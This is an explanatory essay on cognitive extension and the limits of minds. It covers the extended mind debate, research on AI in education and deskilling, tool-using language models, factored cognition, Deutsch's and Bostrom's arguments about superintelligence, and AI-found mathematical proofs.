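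According to Adams and Aizawa, Clark answers that we can reason about sets by picturing overlapping circles, and that the meaning of the overlap is a convention even in the imagination. They reply that a convention fixes what circles on paper mean, but this doesn't show that a mental image gets its meaning in the same way. Lassiter and Kagan (2013) argue in *The coupling-constitution fallacy* that the accusation of a fallacy fails. Aizawa (2010) maintains in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* that even the crudest versions of the mistake remain common among defenders of the extended mind.

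The accusation seems fair against arguments that rely only on close connection. It does less damage to the argument about Otto, which depends on what the notebook does for him. A rock that he always carried and trusted would be closely connected to him too, but it wouldn't store addresses. Pointing out that a pencil can't think by itself doesn't help either, because a single brain cell can't. The disagreement is over premise 2, and whether anything that plays the role of a belief is a belief.

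Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and devices handle information so differently that no single science will cover both. They cite as evidence that phones and computers could not use language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive cars. Machines can now do all three, so this evidence no longer supports the argument, though machines may still do these things differently from brains.

Embedded cognition is a more cautious position. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of this view accept that thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but deny that the surroundings are literally part of the mind. They and Clark would predict the same results from almost any test of a person with a notebook.

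Clark applied his view to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that humans naturally build "hybrid thinking systems", which combine the brain with other resources, and that remembering this should change how we see both the dangers and the promise of AI. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he said he expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI.

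A chatbot fits the 1998 conditions less well than a notebook does. It produces sentences the user has never seen, so she can't have accepted them earlier, and it makes enough mistakes that she shouldn't trust it automatically. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, found that the conditions also fit poorly with smart homes and classrooms that adapt to people without being asked. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new term for writing or drawing with AI, where the machine contributes while the person is still forming her intention.

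### Alone, with the tool and after the tool

Whichever side is right, we can measure the chemist's ability without an AI assistant, with one, and without it again after she has used it for a while. Suppose she can explain 10 of 100 failed catalysts on her own, and 30 with an assistant. She uses it for a year and then loses access. A colleague who also started at 10 works for the same year without AI and reaches 13.

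| Her score after losing the assistant | What happened to her own ability |
|---|---|
| 16 | She improved more than her colleague |
| 12 | She improved, but learned less than her colleague |
| 10 | The assistant helped only while she had it |
| 7 | She lost skill |

In all four cases, her score with the assistant was 30. Both sides would agree on the numbers, but Clark and Chalmers might compare taking the assistant away to removing part of her brain, while Adams and Aizawa would say that taking it away only made her own level visible again.

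Most trials with students compare a group that used AI with a group that did not, then test both without it. If the AI group does worse, its members learned less, like the chemist who scored 12. That is different from losing a skill they already had.

### What students keep

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed many trials of this kind in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). They searched a database of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. They concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand something than students who use it to produce their work, although neither use helps consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article on emerging research, Schwartz (2026) similarly reported that some uses looked more promising than others, but that almost all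 came with caveats.

One trial in the Stanford review measured both kinds of use. Researchers asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, with either AI or ordinary sources. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later, when nobody had AI. But students who had used it mainly to draft their essays wrote better essays only while they had it. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

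In other trials, the benefit disappeared. In one, 22 programmers worked with either a human partner or the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Copilot improved programmers' work while they had it, but their performance fell more afterwards than that of programmers who had worked with a partner. In Brazil, undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation sooner than those who didn't, but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it.

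A study of an online mathematics course relied on the fact that students can paste a written problem into a chatbot more easily than a graph. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising written problems than graph problems. In supervised exams, where cheating was harder, they also did worse on written problems relative to graph problems. The researchers didn't observe anyone using ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason for the two kinds of problem to diverge at that time.

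Trials have had mixed results on whether AI tutors should give hints instead of answers. In a Turkish trial, school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam than students whose AI tutor gave hints written with teachers' guidance. But in a 2026 trial with 199 American students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better than those who got encouragement and hints first. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether it comes as a hint.

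Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic. He counted 49 studies with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. Because researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, he also checked the 14 studies whose plans had definitely been registered in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same proportion, but 14 studies are too few to rule out substantial bias. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of the studies that pool research on AI in education. All of these studies had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

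Deming also describes a course at Brown University that banned AI. Students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam. When the professor made the final exam supervised, many students dropped the course and the average fell to 49 per cent. The two exams may have differed in difficulty, but a gap of 47 points shows how little a score can mean when nobody knows which tools the students used.

### Lost skill and human-AI pairs

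Evidence that experts lose skills they already had is scarcer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After some months of using it, their rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without it. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

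Tools can also improve their users' own skills. Scientific American describes a study in which researchers used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves by human players. After AI beat the best human players, people made better decisions and tried more new moves. They couldn't consult a computer during tournament games, so they must have learned something from the machines that they could use on their own.

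A person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, even though the person can see the AI's answer and add her own knowledge. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that this was true on average, although the pairs usually beat the person alone. Pairs did relatively well at creating things and badly at making decisions. When the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

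Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the chemist answers 82. They disagree on 20, of which the AI gets 14 right and she gets six. If she always recognised which of them was right, the pair would score 96. If she followed her own judgement in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, they would score 86, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI does. To improve on 90, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it.

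The experiments used AI systems that are now old. A better AI makes fewer mistakes for a person to correct, so it should be harder for the two together to outperform the AI alone, unless the person knows something the AI doesn't, as a chemist might after smelling sulphur in the laboratory that morning.

### AI models that run code

AI models also use tools. A language model can write a short program, run it and read the result before it continues. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that tools raised the score of its model gpt-oss-120b from 92.5 to 97.9 per cent on AIME 2025, a competition for strong American school pupils, and from 14.9 to 19.0 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

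*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives scores for two models that could both run Python, a programming language.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | Problems on which it used code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.2% | 92.5% | 77.3% | 99.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99.2% | 91.7% | 76.3% | 66.4% |

One model ran code on almost every problem and the other on two-thirds of them, yet they scored about the same. We can no longer learn much about tools from the easiest of these competitions, because a model that scores 99 per cent has almost no room to improve.

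Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools enlarge the range of problems a model can solve. They offer two proofs. The first imagines a box that returns a random string of m bits for each question and always gives the same string for the same question. A solution requires the box's answer. A model that can consult the box simply reads it, while a model without it has to guess, so

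P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ.

With 256 bits, the model without the tool has less than one chance in 10⁷⁷. This is correct, but it depends on the box containing information that nobody could work out. A calculator and the real scrambling functions that Lin and Xu compare to the box don't contain such information, because a model with enough time could follow their steps in writing. The proof applies better to a search engine, which can supply a fact the model never learned.

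Their second proof concerns length. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model that checked them one at a time in words, at ten tokens each, would need 100 million tokens, far more than a context window of a million. However large the window is, there is some number of checks that fits in a program and doesn't fit in prose. The proof makes several assumptions:

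- The tool's own computation costs nothing, and only the text that goes in and comes out counts.
- The output is short. A program that printed all ten million results would overflow the window too.
- The model can write the right program.
- The model without tools has to follow the same method step by step.

The last assumption limits what the proof shows about solving problems. A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million in a loop, but a model without code can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get the same answer, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line. Lin and Xu count that as a different strategy, so their theorem still holds, but the model has solved the problem without the tool. The model needs code only when no shortcut exists or it can't find one.

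Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to use Python and compared it with a text-only version, allowing each up to 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. The Python version solved about 79 problems (15.4 per cent) that the text-only version could not, and failed on 1.8 per cent that the text-only version could solve. It stayed ahead at every number of attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments, models trained in text alone fell behind their base models after many attempts.

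The figures for repeated attempts compare a model with Python and extra training to one that apparently had neither, so Python may not account for the whole difference. But the model with Python was also about nine percentage points ahead on problems that depend mostly on insight, where a calculator should help little. Lin and Xu read its solutions and found that it often used code to test a guess on several cases before trying to prove it, which is more like the chemist's experiments than her use of a calculator.

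Training the model to use code earlier increased its rounds of code per problem from 1.3 to 3.3 but did not change its accuracy. A model still has to choose what to compute, which is one of the things the tool can't do for it.

### Dividing a problem among many thinkers

Other people can also serve as tools. The chemist could multiply 347 by 286 by having nine assistants work out one small product each and a tenth add up the results. None of them would need to see the whole problem. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind, which is about one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, the study of how people and objects share the work of thinking.

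In a stricter version, called "factored cognition", each worker sees only a small part of a problem and has little time or memory. The organisation Ought studied whether such workers, human or machine, could together solve problems too big for any one of them. In 2023 its researchers split questions about scientific papers into small steps for language models. Whenever the process failed, they looked for the step responsible and divided it further. The models' accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent in describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent on a set of questions about computer science papers.

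The language models did not become more capable during this work. People found the weak steps and decided how to divide them, so some of the intelligence in the finished system came from them. The result is still the system's achievement, because the division worked on papers that the researchers had not read when designing it.

Dividing a task into steps also makes it easier to check. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each worker gets 99 per cent of steps right. One worker per step completes the whole task correctly about 37 per cent of the time. With three workers per step and a majority vote, that rises to about 97 per cent, provided they make their mistakes independently. Three copies of the same AI model might well make the same mistake, and voting would not correct it.

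Dividing a task can make the result worse. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People who had read the books judged about 5 per cent of the results to be as good as the average human summary. Many read like a list of events. A remark in chapter two may become important only in chapter thirty, and someone summarising chapter two alone has no reason to keep it.

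The model that read 500 laboratory reports one at a time did not notice that two failed catalysts had a technician in common. Five hundred assistants who read one report each would miss this too. They could check in minutes who had cleaned the equipment, but only once someone thought to ask.

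## Differences in kind between minds

Any of the five hundred assistants could have understood the answer once somebody had asked who cleaned the equipment. Other answers may be impossible for people to understand with any amount of help. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. This would be a difference in kind, a gap between two minds that no feasible increase in the weaker one's time, memory or tools would close. Vinge used his example of a fast dog to suggest that such a gap separates dogs from people. It is much less clear whether such a gap could separate people from some other mind.

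### Deutsch's argument from computation

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no mind could be so far above ours. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A human brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The only hardware limits on what people can think are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.
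4. Specialised hardware makes no difference. Any part of a brain works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.
5. No AI or alien could therefore understand anything that suitably augmented people could not.

The first premise comes from Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that one simple machine, given an unlimited supply of tape, can imitate every other machine of its type. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do what Turing's machine does, because its rules are easy to follow. Like any real computer, a brain without paper has limited memory, so it is not strictly universal.

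Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory as easily as premise 3 suggests. For example, a faster computer on the chemist's desk speeds up her calculations but not her thoughts. But Deutsch is talking about what is possible in principle, and no known law of physics forbids an implant that would speed up her thoughts.

The larger problem is that someone can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose a program simulates a far more capable chemist, and our chemist carries out its instructions by hand. At one operation a second, she would need about 32 billion years to simulate a single second of thought, even on the lowest estimate that Sotala cites for a simulated brain. If she had enough time, she would eventually write down the correct explanation of why her catalyst fails, but she might not understand it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point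 in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

Deutsch's remarks about apes show that the argument about hardware proves little. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, even though its brain has much less memory than ours. If so, the first four premises apply to apes as well as to people. Yet hardly anybody thinks that an ape with a faster brain, more memory and a laptop would understand quantum theory. It would need a different program. In the same way, more time, memory and tools might not be enough for people to match any other mind, even if rewriting their brains would be.

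The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to vastly greater intelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously within one class. If people are computers in Turing's sense, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of that range. Chalmers added that if nature contains processes more powerful than ordinary computation, an AI that could manipulate the physical world might use them to build a more powerful machine. He was defending the possibility of superintelligence, but his first answer also counts against Deutsch, since two minds can run the same range of programs and still differ in intelligence as much as Einstein and a mouse.

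### Whether people are universal explainers

Deutsch also has to show that people already have the right program. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that they do, because people are "universal explainers" who can explain anything that can be explained. He thinks this ability appeared in a single jump and admits that nobody knows how it works. The claim is much less secure than Turing's theorem, because nobody can define an explanation as exactly as mathematicians can define a computer program.

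In the book, Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something else, he says, Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which is like believing in the supernatural. But something might have a natural explanation that a different mind could understand and ours could not. Deutsch would probably reply that we could run the other mind's program, which returns to the example of the chemist and her 32 billion years of pencil work.

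Patel tests the claim against differences between people. He says between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing, the field that Deutsch founded. Deutsch answers that severe brain damage can limit a person, but that a limit affecting a quarter of the population must be in the software. He mentions a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives, who had to move to a very alien place, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

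Patel then brings up identical twins raised in different families. He says their IQs correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replies that correlations are everywhere, and that some trait researchers have not measured might lead adoptive parents to treat both twins the same way without realising it. He also says that software can be genetic without being unchangeable.

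Patel's explanation of the twins is simpler, because it does not need a trait that nobody has found. But even if genes cause most of the differences in IQ, it doesn't follow that low scorers could never learn quantum computing. Identical twins also have very similar heights, yet average heights rose greatly in many countries during the twentieth century. Deutsch's position is hard to test, because whenever somebody fails to learn something, he can say that they did not want to learn it enough, or that they came from a culture with the wrong concepts. He would need to say what sort of failure would count against his position. It might count, for example, if eager students with excellent teachers, good health and decades to spare still could not learn quantum computing.

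Patel's last example is a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping at the handle. He takes this as a sign that cats have limited creativity, so ours may have limits too. Deutsch thinks the cat is running a very sophisticated program from its genes, like a wolf that dodges trees it has never seen before while chasing a rabbit. He points out that people can sit round a campfire and tell a story about a wolf, which no wolf can do. That large difference puts people above cats, but it doesn't rule out minds above people.

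### What speed and memory cannot buy

Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years.

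In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers have focused too much on whether a machine can solve a problem at all and too little on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The table shows the largest problem each of four methods could solve in 10¹⁸ steps and in a million times as many. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would need about 32 years to take 10¹⁸ steps.

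| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| n³ | 1 million | 100 million |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 |
| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 19 | 24 |

When a method takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 in the same time. If the chemist's problem is of this type, the extra speed Deutsch proposes will hardly help her.

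One of Aaronson's examples is Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. A machine could pass by looking up its replies in a table that lists a suitable one for every possible conversation so far. If conversations had a maximum length, the table would be finite and therefore computable in principle. But with 27 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ texts of a thousand characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Two machines can therefore both be capable of a task in Turing's sense even though only one of them could ever exist.

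These limits apply to every mind. If a superintelligence had no better method than our 2ⁿ-step one, running a million times faster would increase the size of the problems it could solve by only about 20. A better method would help far more. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps is about 10²⁴ times as fast as one that takes 2ⁿ. If another mind found such a method and we did not, no speed-up we could build would make up the difference.

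But a better method would not give the other mind a lasting advantage if people could learn it. People have also found many good methods themselves. By 2006, researchers had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists, even though checking every route would have been hopeless. A stronger mind might find methods that people would never have thought of, but it would differ in kind only if people could not understand those methods even after seeing them.

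### When writing down steps changes what a machine can solve

In one well-studied case, more thinking lets a machine solve a new class of problems. A transformer language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. If the model has to answer immediately, it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, however long the question is.

Suppose the task is to square a number, divide by another number and keep the remainder, then do the same to the result, many times over. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. With much larger numbers, there is thought to be no general shortcut to the thousandth result. A network with 100 layers would probably fail to find it if it had to answer at once. If it can write down each result, it needs only enough layers for a single step, because each step starts from the last result.

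William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write for a question of a given length.

| Intermediate tokens | What a suitable transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more |
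| About n | Also every regular pattern, such as any number of repetitions of AB |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved related results in 2024. They also trained small transformers on tasks that need many steps in sequence, and the models did much better when they could write those steps down.

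The mathematical results show that a network with suitable settings exists, but training may not find those settings. Some of the differences between rows in the table also depend on widely believed assumptions about circuits that the two researchers did not prove. Even so, the table describes a real change in what a machine can do, and running the same network faster without letting it write would not produce that change.

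A difference in speed or working memory is not a difference in kind, because extra time and room for notes close the gap. People already have both, and can keep intermediate results in memory or on paper. They can solve bigger problems if they think for longer, as can any other general computer.

### Truths that a mind may be closed to

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people will never solve certain problems because of how human minds form concepts. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it (quoted in Vlerick and Boudry, 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to the link between the brain and consciousness, and to the answers to old questions about free will, meaning and the self. He thinks these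 problems have scientific answers and involve nothing supernatural.

McGinn has to show that something about human minds makes a true theory unreachable in principle. It is not enough to show that people will never know something. Nobody can see past the edge of the visible universe or predict a truly random event, but any other mind would face the same limits. Scientists might also run out of money or interest before they find a theory, but that would not make it unreachable in principle.

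Vlerick and Boudry accuse him of confusing two meanings of "understand". In the first sense, a person understands a fact if they represent it correctly, with a theory that would be false if the world were different. In the second, a person understands a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other, which gives four possibilities.

| | The theory makes intuitive sense | It does not |
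|---|---|---|
| **People can reach the true theory** | Germs cause disease | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| **They cannot** | They find a false theory convincing | What McGinn thinks is true of consciousness |

According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Physicists can use this theory to predict the results of experiments very accurately, even if none of them can picture what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is mostly about this kind of bafflement. McGinn writes that the head spins when we try to imagine how grey matter could produce consciousness. But it also once went against common sense to say that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

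This answers the argument from bafflement well, but McGinn also has a more specific argument, which Vlerick and Boudry mention only in a footnote. He conjectures that people understand everything by breaking it into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and that no theory of this kind can explain consciousness. That is a claim about which theories people can produce, so the distinction between representing and grasping does not refute it. But McGinn needs to show both that human thought always works this way and that consciousness can't be explained this way, and he has shown neither. Vlerick and Boudry also accept that they have not proved the human mind open to every truth.

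Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) argue in *The end of science?* that people overcome their natural limits with "mind-extension devices", and that these can be combined in open-ended ways. A chemist might use an equation, a diagram, a computer simulation and a colleague together, and the simulation might help her think of a better diagram. Ten devices can be combined in 1,023 ways, counting each one on its own, and twenty in more than a million. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

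An unlimited supply of combinations may not include one that works, just as the infinitely many even numbers do not include 7. Boudry and colleagues also ask their opponents for something nearly impossible, since nobody can examine every combination of devices that people might invent. But their challenge exposes a weakness in comparing people with dogs. Dogs do not invent notations or build instruments, so their limits have stayed about the same for thousands of years. Human limits have moved repeatedly, and nobody has yet identified one that cannot move again.

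### Abilities that people might lack

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence starts from other animals and does not depend on there being questions that people can never answer. In his 2014 book, he notes that elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do, but have no complex language and do not build complicated tools. This suggests that how a brain is organised can matter more than how much it computes, although Cantlon and Piantadosi would put more weight on capacity.

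His second comparison is with people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a familiar tune, although they may have normal hearing and be intelligent in every other way. Bostrom infers that ordinary abilities depend on specialised circuits, and that there could be useful abilities no human has ever had. Somebody with such an ability might do a task that is now hopeless as easily as most of us recognise a tune. *Superintelligence 5* suggests a research project to list such talents and work out what people could achieve with them.

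The argument makes it plausible that such abilities could exist, since evolution is unlikely to have given people every useful one. But Bostrom has not named an example, and a missing ability is not always a difference in kind, because people can often work round it. Somebody with amusia can identify a song with an app, and many people who cannot recognise faces learn to recognise their friends by voice, hair or walk. These methods help less with harder tasks. The app would not let its user improvise a melody that moves an audience, for instance, or hear that somebody else had done so.

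Bostrom distinguishes between a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, and its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it can achieve by first creating other minds. He thinks his three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others.

Suppose our chemist cannot explain her catalyst but builds an AI that can. The explanation was outside her direct reach but within her indirect reach, as is everything else the AI could do. People might therefore have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence if they can build one. A dog cannot reach quantum theory this way, however fast it thinks. But someone could create a mind that understands something without understanding it themselves. If the AI could explain the catalyst to the chemist, Deutsch would seem to be right about that explanation. If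 it could only tell her which catalyst to buy, she would benefit from its understanding without sharing it.

To establish a difference in kind, Bostrom would need a task that another mind can do and that people still cannot do or understand after a great deal of time with the best available tools. Deutsch would need evidence that people can come to understand even the most unfamiliar ideas of a mind unlike ours. Mathematics is one place to look for either kind of evidence, because AI models have recently proved theorems that people had failed to prove, and computers can check that the proofs are correct.

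### Proofs that people did not find

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as a claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is good enough. An example is colouring the towns on a map when each road has a rule by which the colour of the town at one end determines the colour of the town at the other. The conjecture implies that, when there are many colours, no efficient method can always distinguish a map where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from one where hardly any can, unless a large class of other seemingly hard problems is also easy.

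The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. This one was built recursively and resembled none of the standard codes for such problems. She called it "alien craziness" and compared the paper to something written on psychedelics.

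This is weak evidence of a difference in kind. Moshkovitz wrote the messages on the evening of the release, and Aaronson reported the next day that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. She was also complaining about the writing, because essential claims were scattered across the paper and some citations were irrelevant. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, to state what one part of the construction achieved, it gathered the claims for her. She said there was a lot to learn "from the aliens", and suspected that there might also be a proof using a more natural code.

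People made faster progress with another result released on the same day. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, and OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published less than two weeks later, reports that human experts had already unpacked the proof. They had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected old ones in ways nobody had noticed. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

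In this case the AI found a proof that people had failed to find, and experts could then follow it. Every student who learns calculus also understands proofs they did not find themselves, because recognising that a series of steps works is usually much easier than choosing those steps from all the possible ones.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is a harder test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, several people had run the first checks successfully by the end of the day, although nobody yet understood the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two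 leading Lean organisations confirmed it the next day.

Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but some are dissatisfied. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in an email quoted by Quanta Magazine that mathematics aims to answer the question "why?" and that this proof does not answer it at all. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally contained ideas that mathematicians can share and that anyone with the training can check without trusting somebody else.

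In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, this resembles having a true theory without grasping it. But there may not even be a theory to grasp, since a long series of correct steps need not contain one that explains why the primes behave as they do. Somebody could also know that each step is valid and miss the main idea, just as a person can check every move of a chess game without seeing the winner's plan.

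So far, the main obstacle seems to be the proof's length. Landymore reports that a version in ordinary language is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. A mathematician who carefully read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to finish. A hundred mathematicians could split it and finish in three months, but each would know only one-hundredth of the proof, and they might not see how the parts fit together. Someone who thought a thousand times faster could read it all in under nine days. None of this suggests that people lack the necessary concepts.

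Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians could tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess. If the comparison is right, the proof was a success for search and is a poor example of the unfamiliar abilities Bostrom describes. But Zador is not a mathematician, and he based his map of the proof on an automatic analysis of the text and code, so experts may still find ideas in the proof that he missed.

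Mathematicians can also replace a bad proof with a better one. In a lecture quoted by McBurnett, Terence Tao called for less emphasis on proving something first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof for it. An AI could help with this. There may also be a human proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove a more general version of the hypothesis without AI. Quanta Magazine reported that many number theorists were waiting for further checks.

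#### Explaining the work on video

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has introduced a rule that tests whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and warns of speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. Every submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear in it and explain the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

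The rule assumes that people can understand proofs that machines helped to find, and that it is reasonable to require this for publication. The rule will not show how often people can understand such proofs, because authors who don't understand their results may not submit them. Some may also memorise an explanation that an AI wrote. Questioning authors live would be a better test, since someone who has only memorised a script will struggle to say what would go wrong if one assumption changed.

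#### Theorems with no short proof

Some proofs may be hard to digest because no short version exists. Some short statements have only extremely long proofs. If every provable statement had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from the statement's length, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. But Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is one of those short statements with only extremely long proofs, but Masullo's draft would be good evidence that it isn't, if the proof holds up.

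A theorem like this would be hard for any mind to take in. At about 500 tokens a page, the 60,000-page version of Alpöge's proof comes to 30 million tokens, thirty times the size of a one-million-token context window. A model with that window would have to rely on notes and summaries, much as a human reader would.

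## Input and output: how information and action limit a mind

A mathematician can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reasoning alone, because everything she needs follows from the axioms. A chemist studying a factory's catalyst also needs experimental results. If two explanations fit all her results equally well, she can't determine which is right by thought alone and has to get another result. Even when she has the right explanation, someone has to change the catalyst before the factory benefits.

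### How many bits it takes to find an explanation

In the game of Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The best questions split the remaining possibilities in half, so twenty answers can tell apart 2²⁰ things, or about a million. An answer that was equally likely to be yes or no provides one bit of information, so telling apart N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits.

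Suppose the chemist has to run experiments to find which of 10,000 equally likely causes is the right one. Log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, so she needs at least 14 yes-or-no results to be sure of finding it. At two experiments a day, that takes a week, even if she can think infinitely fast.

The number of experiments she needs depends on what she already knows and how good her instruments are. If her knowledge of chemistry leaves only 50 plausible causes, six results are enough. An instrument with eight possible readings can provide up to three bits per result. But if a yes-or-no test is wrong one time in ten, each result provides only about 0.53 bits, and she will need 25 or more results to be reasonably sure.

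Reasoning can't supply information that the data lack. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) gives the example of someone who says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the sex of the third from that. But a good reasoner can find details that other people have missed, such as the technician who appeared in two of the 500 laboratory reports. When the chemist is stuck, she often can't tell whether her data lack the answer or she has overlooked it.

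### What a mind could learn from three frames of video

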